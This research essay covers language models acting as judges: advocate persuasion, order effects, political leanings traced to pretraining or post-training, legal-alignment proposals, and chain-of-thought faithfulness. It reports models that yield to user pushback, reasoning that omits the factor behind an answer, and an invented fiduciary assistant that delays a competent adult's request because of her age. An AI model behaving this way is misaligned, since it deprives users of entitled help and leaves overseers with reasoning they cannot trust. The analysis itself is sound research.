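The second and third columns suggest that GPT-5-nano could hardly tell the arguments apart. This may be why it seems the most independent judge in the first column, since a judge that decides at random gives every advocate half the wins. The larger closed models resisted one-sided arguments much better and usually favored the same side of a case whoever argued it. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a significant preference in 87% of the cases. The stronger models therefore seem to form their own view of a dispute, but the advocate can still change the result.

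The order of the arguments is the clearest extra-legal factor here, because reversing it changes neither the law nor the facts. Three set-ups consistently favored the party whose arguments came first, and five consistently favored the party whose arguments came second. In the rest, reversing the order changed some decisions but favored neither position overall.

It is harder to tell whether the stronger advocates won through better law or better writing. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If legal content mattered most, this should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. The gap narrowed in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never significantly. When a model argued against itself, the version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with success rates between 51% and 68%. Judges also tended to be easier to persuade in American cases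 than in Irish ones. Models probably know American law better, so this suggests that the judges were partly assessing legal content, though the difference was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

Arguments based mainly on the wording of a legal text won more often than those based mainly on a rule's purpose. The pattern is consistent with formalism, but it could also arise if advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its arguments, while the other three did so in 55% to 66%.

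Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of them. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did. The models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last, so the models may have responded to something that the graduates did not value. One untested explanation is that, because judges borrow wording from briefs, a model trained on judicial opinions might favor an argument that reads like an opinion.

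Post-training can also make a model easier to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its original decision 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and an opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to training for helpfulness, which can teach a model to agree with the user. The GPT models did not show the increase.

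The study has no human judges for comparison, so it can't show whether a 70% success rate for the better advocate is unusually high. Court records can't easily provide a comparable rate for human judges because better lawyers may attract stronger cases or wealthier clients. But the arguments are short enough that researchers could give the same 15 cases to practising judges.

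## Policy leanings, and whether they come from legal text, general text or post-training

A judge's policy leanings persist from case to case even as the parties and advocates change, so a language model with such leanings should tilt the same way across many disputes. Researchers have looked for this tilt by asking models about Supreme Court cases and giving them voter survey questions. Most assistants lean left by American standards, at least on the surveys. The findings conflict on whether pretraining or post-training is responsible, and the largest studies provide little evidence about the role of court opinions in particular.

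### Opinions on 32 Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares models' views on 32 Supreme Court cases with the views expressed in pretraining text. Its questions come from a survey by the political scientists Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, which asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. Each question describes the issue in everyday language and offers two answers, one of which matches the Court's ruling. In one case, the Court blocked New York's limits on religious gatherings during the pandemic. In the survey, 53.6% of respondents agreed that states cannot prohibit such gatherings, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

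The eight models, GPT-4o and seven open models, were all finished assistants. Each answered every question 30 times, in six formats, and its score for a case was the share of its answers that agreed with the Court.

To score the training text, Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents about each case, using two topic keywords and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, the terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". The search found between 57 and 2,005 documents per case in Dolma, the corpus used to train the open model OLMo. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's position) to 5 (strongly supportive) or marked it as unrelated. The average rating, converted to a probability, was the corpus's score for that case. The 87 Dolma documents for *Bostock*, for example, had an average rating of 4.75.

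Answers from two versions of OLMo tended to agree with the Court in the same cases as text in the Dolma corpus did, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.63. At the higher correlation, the corpus scores account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers, but with only 32 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.80. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. One exception was Llama 3 70B, whose answers had a correlation of 0.48 with Democrats' opinions and 0.53 with a corpus similar to its training data, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

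The OLMo result does not show that Dolma caused the model's leanings, because six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, whether or not they had trained on them. The cases' scores were also very similar across the three corpora. It is safer to conclude that most of these models resemble general web text on these issues.

The scoring method may also inflate the correlations. Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the models tested. If it tends to rate ambiguous documents as supporting its own views, and other assistants share those views, the corpora will appear closer to the models' views than they are. Such an error is possible because, in a small check, its ratings correlated at only 0.68 with a human annotator's.

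Most of the documents are not legal text, although the questions concern court cases. Xu and colleagues retrieved only documents of fewer than about 4,000 words, which excludes many full Supreme Court opinions. Their sample document for a case on gun control is an article about Barack Obama and gun sales. The survey questions include no statute or precedent for the model to apply, so its answer is a political opinion, not a legal decision.

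### Models on the same scale as the justices

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked models to decide cases. They told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, gave it descriptions of 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026, and had it choose "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". They then placed models and justices on a single left–right scale using a standard method from political science. In its usual form, the method assumes that

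P(voter i chooses side A in case j) = Φ(b(j) × θ(i) − a(j))

Here θ(i) is the position of a justice or model, and Φ turns any number into a probability. The value a(j) reflects how strongly the case favors one side regardless of who is voting, and b(j) reflects how sharply it divides left from right. The program uses only the votes to find the positions that best explain who voted with whom. The researchers used Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg to set the conservative and liberal ends of the scale.

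The researchers left out models that answered "Neither" more than half the time. Every model they placed on this scale was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. The models nearest the center included GPT 5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B, while a few small models were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. The researchers had individual justices' votes for only 1,444 of the cases.

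This is weak evidence that the models decide cases by political preference. The typical model sided about equally often with the usual vote of Republican appointees and that of Democratic appointees. Its variance was 0.99, where 1 is an exactly even split, so at most about 55% of its votes went to one side. The justices' variance of 0.30 corresponds to voting with their own side about 92% of the time. Aldahoul and colleagues explain that the text of a case rarely makes clear which outcome is liberal. Noise may also affect some placements, since Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models furthest to the left, was also the one whose answers depended most on the order of the options.

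The same models were much more consistent on survey questions. Aldahoul and colleagues used 46 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, healthcare and policing from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Every model gave answers on the Democratic side overall, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat.

### Before and after post-training

To find where this lean came from, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The table shows how far each model moved left after tuning.

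| Model | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

The base versions were near the political center, except that Llama's scored −1.73 on the 2022 survey, between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three models scored around −2.75 on that survey. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced the lean or greatly amplified it. Llama's change is better described as amplification, because its base model already leaned Democratic on that survey.

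The three base models scored near the center because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not because their answers were moderate. Base models can also fail to answer such questions meaningfully. The researchers excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, argue that political questions asked without context give unstable results. They put answers from human surveys into the prompt as examples, which made the measurements more stable and gave base and tuned models a common format. They too found that instruction tuning can change the direction of a model's political bias.

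Other comparisons find that the effect of post-training depends on the type of bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested seven pairs of base and chat models from the United States, France and China on questions such as whose military action was justified. It attributes the models' geopolitical bias to post-training and reports that the language of the question can amplify that bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed one OLMo model through four stages of training. The bias it calls "deep" stayed close to its pretrained level, while the bias it calls "shallow" grew at every later stage.

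Post-training may also affect responses to open and indirect cues differently. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated a person's race but substantial bias when the person's dialect implied it, particularly after training on human feedback. An assistant's decisions might therefore be unaffected by a statement that a party belongs to a disfavored group but still be affected by facts that imply it. The sentencing audit built from Chinese judgments stated most features openly, so it could have missed this kind of bias.

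### Why the results seem to conflict

Xu and colleagues connect models' views to pretraining text, while Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the models' lean mainly to post-training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sharpen this disagreement by also testing base models. They used three model families with different training data and scored both the data and the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation between the data's scores and the models' scores was 0.88, and most base models already showed it before post-training.

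The studies measure two different things. A correlation compares the pattern of a model's answers across issues with the pattern in the corpus, while a position on a left–right scale is closer to an average. Post-training can shift the average a long way and leave much of the pattern in place. The invented figures below illustrate this with the percentage of support for each of four rulings.

| Ruling | Corpus | Base model | Assistant |
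|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal ruling A | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Liberal ruling B | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Conservative ruling C | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Conservative ruling D | 40 | 50 | 30 |

The base model's answers have a correlation of 1 with the corpus, but the model has no political lean because its average support is 60% for both liberal and conservative rulings. Post-training then adds 20 points to its support for each liberal ruling and subtracts 20 from its support for each conservative one. The resulting assistant supports liberal rulings 40 points more than conservative ones on average, but its answers still have a correlation of 0.45 with the corpus. Researchers could therefore correctly find an effect of pretraining by measuring the correlation, or an effect of post-training by measuring the lean.

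The figures for Dolma fit this explanation. By Xu and colleagues' averages, its documents supported liberal and conservative rulings about equally, at roughly 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5. A uniform push to the left in post-training would therefore weaken the correlation between OLMo and Dolma rather than create it. However, Xu and colleagues tested no base models, so they cannot show that the pattern came from pretraining. They found no link with OLMo's post-training data, but one of the two post-training data sets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

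Ceron and colleagues also offer a possible reason for the leftward shift. In the pretraining data they sampled, left-leaning documents were about 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In OLMo's post-training data, the ratio was 4.5 in one data set and 6.3 in another. But only about 2.5% of post-training documents were political, and the researchers did not retrain a model without them. Instructions to be helpful or to avoid offense could also change a model's political answers.

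These results concern political opinions and don't show whether a model's leaning affects its decisions when the law is fixed. A sharper test would use pairs of cases that differ only in their politics. Suppose a rule allows police to break up a demonstration that blocks the entrance to a building. In one case the demonstrators oppose abortion and stand outside a clinic. In the other they oppose a war and stand outside a military recruiting office, blocking just as much of the doorway. If a model approves of the police action more readily in one case, its decisions are affected by a policy leaning that is irrelevant under the rule.

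### Training models on court opinions

Researchers can study the effect of legal text by training copies of one model on different sets of legal documents. Malic, Kumari and Liu (2023) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on subsets of American case law divided by period and by the political lean of the state where each court sits. They then gave the models legal passages with a blank where a race would go. They considered a model fair, or "blind", if it gave every option the same probability. They report that the models learned to associate different races with different legal contexts.

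Every copy began as the same GPT-2, so differences between the copies come from the case law, apart from random variation in training. But, as with word embeddings, an association may reflect the subjects of the cases rather than a judge's prejudice. Accurate accounts of school segregation cases could be enough to make a model fail the blindness test. The test also measures which word the model predicts, and a model could have such an association without deciding cases differently. Finally, a state's politics are only a rough guide to those of its judges.

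Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, trained a separate GPT-2 model for each of the nine Supreme Court justices who served together from 2010 to 2016. Hamilton first trained one model on the Court's unanimous cases, then trained a copy of it on each justice's opinions. Given the subject of a new case, each model generated an opinion and a vote, and the majority vote determined the outcome.

The system predicted the Court's decision correctly in 60% of 96 held-out cases. Hamilton also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

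kappa = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

The kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results for individual justices ranged from 65% for Samuel Alito to 50% for Antonin Scalia. A single model trained on the Court's majority opinions scored 54%. With 96 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the six-point advantage of the separate justice models over the single model could easily be luck. If the advantage were reliable, it would mean that justices' separate opinions contain information that is lost when a researcher pools them.

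Hamilton notes that the models did better than chance even though they invented precedents, and suggests that the Court's decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasons. A simpler explanation is that the case descriptions revealed part of the answer. GPT-3 wrote them by summarizing each syllabus, the Court's official summary of a decision, which includes the result. Hamilton asked GPT-3 only for what the party bringing the case wanted, but the wording could still have hinted at who won.

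Hamilton also found that the models were better at predicting justices who were less willing to overturn precedent, and inferred that conservative justices act on ideology. The correlation of 0.56 comes from nine justices, and chance would produce one that large about 12% of the time. Predictability is also poor evidence of ideology, since a judge who follows precedent strictly should be easy to predict.

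Another design keeps the legal documents and changes only what they reveal about the parties. *InSaAF* (2024), a study of models and Indian law, compared an original model with two copies, one fine-tuned on legal examples that mentioned the identity of the accused and one on examples that omitted it. If the copies treat identity differently, the mentions of identity in the training examples are the likely cause. The same approach could test policy leanings by training one copy on full opinions and another on opinions without the details that reveal a case's politics.

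### Continued pretraining and attribution

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples approximates pretraining poorly. Continued pretraining comes closer, because the model keeps predicting the next word in a large amount of new text. The best-known political study of this kind is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), by Shangbin Feng, Park and colleagues. According to *It's the humans, not the data*, the political slant of the text predicted how the models later behaved on contested topics. Xu and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that post-training changes political views relatively little. That claim is hard to reconcile with the shifts of up to 3.4 points that Aldahoul and colleagues found in newer models.

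To test the effect of legal text, a researcher could continue training one copy of a base model on judicial opinions and another on the same amount of statutes and regulations. Both copies would learn legal vocabulary, but only the first would see decided disputes. If the first showed a new leaning in the demonstration cases, the opinions would be the likely source. This would show that opinions can teach a leaning, but not how much they contribute to an ordinary model, where court text may be well under 1% of the training data and is mixed with everything else.

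Attribution methods work in the other direction, from a model's answer back to its training documents. The influence of a document can be defined as

influence = log p(answer | training with the document) − log p(answer | training without it)

Retraining a large model without each document in turn is impractical, so these methods estimate the effect of removing a document. Even an exact figure could mislead for a factor that recurs across many cases. If a thousand opinions show the same leaning, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each seems unimportant. The useful measure is the combined influence of all the opinions.

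Xu and colleagues' method could provide a first estimate with little work. A researcher could sort the documents about each case into court opinions, briefs, commentary and news, remove the length limit, and score each group separately. If a base model's answers matched the court opinions in cases where the opinions and news disagreed, legal text would be the more likely source. The evidence would still be correlational, and 32 cases are too few to separate four sources.

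### The decisive experiment

The strongest test would pretrain two models that are identical except that only one sees court text, then give both the same post-training and test them before and after it. The outcome to measure is the tilt in the demonstration cases:

tilt = P(police action lawful | anti-abortion protest) − P(police action lawful | anti-war protest)

The base models would again receive each case as an unfinished opinion. These invented results, in percentage points, show how to read the comparison.

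| Pretraining | Tilt before post-training | Tilt after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| With court text | 8 | 15 |
| Without court text | 3 | 12 |
| Difference due to court text | 5 | 3 |

Before post-training, court text accounts for 5 of the base model's 8 points of tilt and the rest of the pretraining data for the other 3, so the base model has absorbed a leaning from legal text. Post-training raises the tilt of the model that saw court text by 7 points, to 15, but only 3 of those 15 points depend on court text. Someone who tested only the assistant would find a large tilt and could not tell that most of it came from sources other than court text. If the last figure in the bottom row were zero, post-training would have erased the contribution of court text.

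The researchers would have to replace the court text so that both models train on the same amount of data. Statutes and regulations are a natural choice, though there may not be enough of them. The researchers would also have to remove copies of opinions from the rest of the data, since news sites and blogs quote them at length. They would need to decide whether to keep legal commentary too, because it describes cases and has political leanings of its own. A third model, trained with commentary but no opinions or briefs, would separate the effect of commentary from that of the court text.

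A model that has never seen a judicial opinion may be worse at legal reasoning. Stating the rule in the prompt reduces this problem. Using the tilt also helps, because general incompetence should affect both versions of a case equally. The researchers should still check that both models can apply the rule in cases with no political content. They should also train each model several times from different random starting points, since a five-point difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

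Policy leanings are harder to detect than sympathy because they may cancel out across a corpus. Most judges may react to a sick shopkeeper in a similar way, but judges appointed by different parties often lean in opposite directions. A model trained on opinions from both could show no average tilt even if it had learned a great deal about judges' politics. That knowledge would appear only when the text indicated who was deciding. The researchers should therefore also begin the unfinished opinion with the name of a liberal or a conservative judge. If the name changes the result more in the model that saw court text, that model has learned from the opinions how particular judges lean. This ability would matter a great deal to users who ask how a certain judge would rule, though little to those who ask for a neutral ruling.

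A result of zero would be hard to interpret without a check that the experiment can detect absorption. Before training, the researchers could plant a pattern in some of the opinions, for instance by editing them so that tenants whose buildings have green doors win more often. If the model then favors those tenants but shows no tilt in the demonstration cases, the method works and the political pattern in the opinions is probably too weak or too mixed to learn. If it shows neither effect, the model may be too small, or the opinions too few, for the experiment to reveal anything about judges' politics.

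## What follows for specifying AI behavior by legal text

Some researchers want to use law to specify how AI systems should behave in general, not only in legal work. For example, an assistant that manages someone's savings would follow laws, legal standards and decided cases as well as its developer's rules. If models also respond to factors that legal texts leave unstated, giving a model a legal text to follow may determine less of its behavior than it appears to.

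### The proposal

Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, starts from the problem that nobody can list the right action for every situation an AI system will meet, and training covers only a small sample of those situations. Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because contracting parties and legislators cannot foresee every case. One legal solution is a standard, such as reasonable care, which people learn to apply to situations that nobody planned for. Nay uses the example of fiduciary duty, which requires trustees and others with power over someone's affairs to act in that person's best interests.

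Nay also argues that law has a better claim to guide AI systems than the alternatives. Developers are remote from most of the people their systems affect, and it is unclear who should choose the ethics to build in. Democratic law at least comes from a public process. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, but he considers it more legitimate than surveys, people's labels for ethical situations or developers' own beliefs. Law also offers a way to check a model's answers, since courts can rule on whether an action met a standard, and legal experts can give an opinion when no court has ruled.

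*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that has followed. Some of it aims to make AI systems comply with the content of the law, for example by having a coding agent respect copyright when it builds a website. Other researchers adapt legal methods of interpretation to help a model apply a vague instruction such as "respect privacy". A 2025 study by He and colleagues, for example, explored whether canons of interpretation, the traditional maxims for reading statutes, can reduce ambiguity in the written principles that developers use to train models. Others borrow legal structures, such as agency law's limits on what an employee may do in an employer's name.

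Kolt and colleagues call law only a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behavior, because it does not address many moral questions. They also acknowledge that law is often indeterminate and contested.

Both works expect a model to learn from more than statutes. Nay wants developers to use the data that legal processes generate, and Kolt and colleagues suggest adding opinions, briefs and other legal texts to pretraining, or repeating those already there. The dispute is therefore over what a model learns from this material besides the law.

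### The argument against it

The findings about judges and models suggest a four-step argument:

1. Legal text leaves some cases open.
2. When a model decides an open case, it fills the gap with what it has learned.
3. What it has learned includes factors that the text does not state.
4. In open cases, therefore, the corpus and later training specify the model's behavior, and the text does not.

If this is right, the proposal loses much of its democratic appeal in those cases. Legislatures enact statutes in public, and courts publish reasons they are prepared to defend. But no legislature has endorsed the stereotypes in judges' prose, and no court has announced that a defendant's likability affects what a criminal statute means.

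### How well the evidence supports it

Almost nobody disputes that legal text leaves some cases open. Nay values standards because drafters cannot foresee everything, and even judges who share a method of interpretation can disagree about one phrase. Pruss and Allen (2025) use the example of *Bostock*, the Supreme Court case about firing employees for being gay, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Samuel Alito both claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex, but reached opposite results. Telling a model to follow the ordinary meaning of the law therefore does not settle how it should decide *Bostock*.

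The claim that a model fills such gaps with what it has learned is also sound but incomplete. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden asked two models whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes, applies to the governor of Colorado. ChatGPT gave a plausible argument that it does not, and Claude 3 Opus gave an equally plausible argument that it does. The answer depends on whether "soldier" is read literally or also covers government officials, and each model chose a reading without the user asking it to. A single exchange can't show that training caused the difference, though, because models' answers are partly random.

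In a small simulation, Coan and Surden also gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from the Supreme Court's recent decisions on abortion and on race in university admissions. The models' answers were consistent with each other but changed with the wording of the prompt. Both models reversed their answers in every case when the researchers raised standard counterarguments. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, and the larger models in Suttle and Lillis's persuasion study were harder to sway, at least when the argument did not come from the user. Still, the simulation shows that the person asking can fill part of the gap, so the argument's conclusion should include the prompt as well as the corpus and later training.

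Other influences are harder for the user to see. Coan and Surden point out that developers add hidden instructions to each conversation, and that some assistants store facts about their users. A judge who often asks for originalist analysis, which interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, might later get it without asking.

Pruss and Allen make a related argument about judges who use models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested using models this way in a 2024 case about whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters hope the practice will leave less room for judges' own views. Pruss and Allen argue that even if every judge used the same model and prompt, subjective choices would move into the training data and the developer's design decisions, where judges are less able to notice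 them.

Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested several prompts about the rule "no vehicles in the park" and chose the one whose answers matched an earlier survey of what people count as a vehicle. Pruss and Allen think Engel and McAdams first chose the result they considered correct, then built the question to reproduce it. A developer who adjusts an assistant until its answers look legally right would be doing much the same.

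Coan and Surden call the general idea a "law of conservation of judgment". When someone removes a value judgment from one stage of a decision, it reappears at another, where someone else may make it. Both papers argue this point without measuring it, so they do not show how much the hidden choices affect a typical case.

The evidence that models have learned unstated factors is mixed. Opinions contain traces of judges' attitudes and politics, and some models change their decisions when an experimenter changes something legally irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. But sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal, and nobody has shown that legal text caused any current assistant to respond to a legally irrelevant factor. Nay's idea of checking models against court rulings could make models more likely to absorb such factors. A developer who rewards a model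 for matching courts' results also rewards it for matching whatever produced them, including factors the judges left out of their opinions.

Even if models have absorbed no extra-legal factors, something other than the text determines the answer when the text leaves a case open and the model answers anyway. A model that resolves every doubt by following the literal wording is also applying a learned habit, one that few statutes require. It is unproven that judges' hidden reactions, rather than general text, post-training or the prompt, have much influence on these answers.

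### "Act as a loyal fiduciary would"

Kolt and colleagues discuss proposals to give AI assistants a fiduciary duty of loyalty. Under such a duty, an assistant handling a user's financial transactions would stay within the authority the user had granted, avoid conflicts of interest and ask for clarification when necessary. Two developers could start from the same base model and give their assistants the same instruction, "act as a loyal fiduciary would".

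One developer continues pretraining a model on cases about family trusts, where most beneficiaries were elderly or very young. The other uses disputes between business partners, most of whom had lawyers. Both sets of cases are invented. The judges in both state the same rule, that a fiduciary must put the other person's interests first and disclose any conflict. But judges in the trust cases usually ruled against fiduciaries who had let an elderly person take a large risk, although the rule does not mention age. Judges in the partnership cases usually accepted any risk that a partner had knowingly chosen.

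A user now asks her assistant to put half her savings into her nephew's restaurant. She is a competent adult, understands the risk and has a pension that covers her living costs. Loyalty could mean carrying out her wishes or protecting her from a bad investment. The table gives invented probabilities that each model carries out a request at once, without delaying to make the user reconsider. The last column is

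gap = |P(acts at once | family-trust model) − P(acts at once | partnership model)|

| Request | Family-trust model | Partnership model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a fund that secretly pays the developer a commission | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Invest in the restaurant, user aged 44 | 65% | 90% | 25 points |
| Invest in the restaurant, user aged 74 | 35% | 88% | 53 points |

Both models almost always refuse the secret-commission request, so the instruction is enough to determine their behavior there. It is not enough for the restaurant request, where the models differ by 53 points for the older user. The instruction, the request and the base model are the same, so this difference comes from the cases. Of those 53 points, 25 also appear for the younger user and reflect the family-trust model's greater caution in general. The other 28 depend on the user's age.

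Whether age is an extra-legal factor here depends on the law. A fiduciary might properly consider how long a client has to recover from a loss, although the pension makes that much less relevant. If the applicable law treats all competent adults alike, the family-trust model has absorbed an extra-legal factor from legal text, and the user would find that it obeys her less readily than it obeys her daughter.

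A gap of zero would not prove that the instruction had determined the models' answers. Suppose the judges in both sets of cases distrusted relatives who ask for money. Both models might then delay an investment in the nephew's restaurant and approve an identical investment in a stranger's. The gap would be zero because both models had learned the same unstated factor. To find it, a researcher would have to change the nephew to a stranger and compare a single model's answers to the two versions.

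The developers could remove most of the gap by adding a sentence such as "carry out any lawful instruction from a competent adult after one warning". But that sentence would then determine the model's behavior, which the fiduciary standard was supposed to do. Nay turned to standards because nobody can write a sentence like this for every situation. The standard is therefore most useful in the cases where the model's behavior depends most on its training.

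Real assistants would probably differ less than these two, because they share much of their general training text, court opinions are a small part of that text, and similar post-training could push them toward similar answers.

### Human judges also rely on a shared background

A judge who applies "reasonable care" also draws on sources outside the statute, such as legal training, professional experience and ordinary life. If this is acceptable in judges, it is not obvious why it should disqualify a model. Kolt and colleagues add that ambiguity affects every instruction in natural language, including the documents that developers already write for their models. They observe that guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" amounts to a few short scenarios, whereas a legal standard comes with many decided cases.

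The argument gives no reason to prefer a developer's rules to legal ones, because a model has to fill the gaps in both. It does show that a text that works well among judges may work differently in a model, because the model interprets it against a different background. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o and the judges had essentially the same legal materials but responded to different parts of them.

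Legislators can partly predict how judges will read a statute because both belong to the same legal culture. It is much harder for them to predict how a model will read it if the developer does not disclose the training data. The legal system can also limit the effect of one judge's peculiarities, since litigants can appeal, colleagues can dissent, and the next case may go to another judge. A widely used assistant could apply the same peculiarity to millions of people. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems might magnify the biases in existing law as well as reproduce them.

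### The unstated factors may be the law's good sense

Llewellyn admired much of what he found behind the stated rules. When New York courts held buyers to their bargains in a falling market, they arguably applied the waiver rule more sensibly than its wording suggested. A model that had learned only the wording would also have enforced the rule against a buyer with an honest complaint about hidden defects. Kolt and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. A car that never exceeded the speed limit, even on an emergency trip to a hospital, would disrupt a practice that the public and lawmakers implicitly accept.

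This is a good reason not to remove every unstated factor from a model. But it also supports the argument's conclusion, because if a model interprets the law well thanks to good sense in the corpus, its behavior still comes from the corpus. Someone also has to separate the good sense from the prejudice, since next-word training rewards any pattern that predicts the text, whether it is the courts' reaction to opportunistic buyers or a stereotype about women.

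One way to separate legitimate extra-legal factors from illegitimate ones is to ask whether a court or legislature would accept the factor if someone stated it openly. Oliphant's distinction between sellers and employees passed this test, since judges and legislators later wrote it into law. A rule that a sympathetic defendant's forged visa is not a forgery would fail. Developers can apply the test only to factors that someone has identified, and the most troubling ones may still be unidentified.

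### Legal text still settles easy cases

Coan and Surden describe a routine case as one in which nearly all reasonable judges would reach the same result, whatever their method or ideology. They expect models to agree with human judges most consistently in such cases, which are much more common in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court. The law also clearly forbids much of the conduct that people fear from AI systems, including fraud, computer hacking and insider trading. For these purposes, a lower bound is valuable even if it leaves many harder questions unanswered.

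This limits the argument considerably. Open cases are probably also rarer in an assistant's work than in a legal corpus, because clear disputes seldom reach a judge. But even if only 1% of requests were open cases, an assistant that handles a million requests a day would face 10,000 of them.

Recognizing which cases are open is a harder problem for the model. GPT-4o seems to have treated the war-crimes appeal as settled, although the judges did not. Coan and Surden warn that models give confident answers even to questions on which reasonable interpreters disagree. A developer could train an assistant to ask its user before acting in an open case, as agency law sometimes requires human agents to do. But the assistant would learn when to ask from its training examples, which would again supply guidance that the legal text does not.

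### Developers can choose the corpus or override it

According to Kolt and colleagues, developers can change the pretraining data, write legal principles into post-training, add instructions for a particular country or profession, filter a model's output, or translate some rules into computer code. Adding an instruction takes far fewer resources than new pretraining. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, moved some models' political answers a long way to the left, so it could presumably also weaken a model's reaction to a user's age.

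These tools give developers control, but developers must still choose cases, examples and ratings that the legal text does not determine. In the fiduciary example, a developer would have to decide whether the family-trust cases or the partnership cases better describe an assistant's relationship with its user. Two companies could adopt the same standard, choose differently, and both claim to follow the law. Translating a rule into code also requires a choice, because the programmer must decide what counts as "best interests".

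This matters especially for Nay's argument, because he turned to law partly to keep developers' own beliefs from deciding how AI systems treat everyone else. If developers select the corpus and correct the result, their beliefs come back into the process. Kolt and colleagues recommend giving outsiders access to the instructions developers use and their choices of legal data. Outsiders could then examine and criticize those choices, although developers would still make them.

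Developers can correct only the extra-legal factors they detect, and a model may still respond to indirect cues after they have dealt with the explicit ones. They would therefore need to test both kinds of cue before concluding that an override had worked.

### Whether a model's reasons would expose the factor

Law often requires officials to give reasons so that others can check their decisions. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the same by providing legally valid justifications. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the family-trust model delayed the investment because of the user's age, a supervisor might hope to find that reason in the chain of thought and correct it.

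On the realist view, judges find the justifications in their opinions after they have decided. If both results in a doubtful case have respectable justifications, a legally valid one shows that the decision is defensible but not what caused it. Coan and Surden quote a later writer, Timothy Capurso, who draws on Frank to suggest that judges may unintentionally leave the influences behind a hunch out of their opinions.

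Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that because this process is hard to observe, researchers usually look for inconsistent behavior. A model might give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justify each with different reasoning. It might change its answer because of a hint in the prompt, then argue for the new answer. Or its reasoning might contradict its final answer. The paper reports that models that write long chains of thought are generally more faithful than others, but "still not entirely faithful".

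Another method is to alter the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a Claude model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If corrupting the reasoning does not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on it. *Lie to Me* notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result in arithmetic does not guarantee one in law.

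*Lie to Me* also reviews a study in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without extended reasoning. But the study used only multiple-choice questions with sycophancy hints, which suggest what answer the user prefers. A reaction to a type of situation may be harder to put into words than a user's stated preference, particularly if the reaction comes from thousands of cases in which no judge described it.

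Other research covered by *Lie to Me* separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether an observer can use the reasoning to see what the model is doing. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor. In the fiduciary example, every sentence in the family-trust model's reasoning could be true. Restaurants often fail, half of someone's savings is a large sum, and a short delay does little harm. But the reasoning would omit that the model usually ignores these points when the user is 44.

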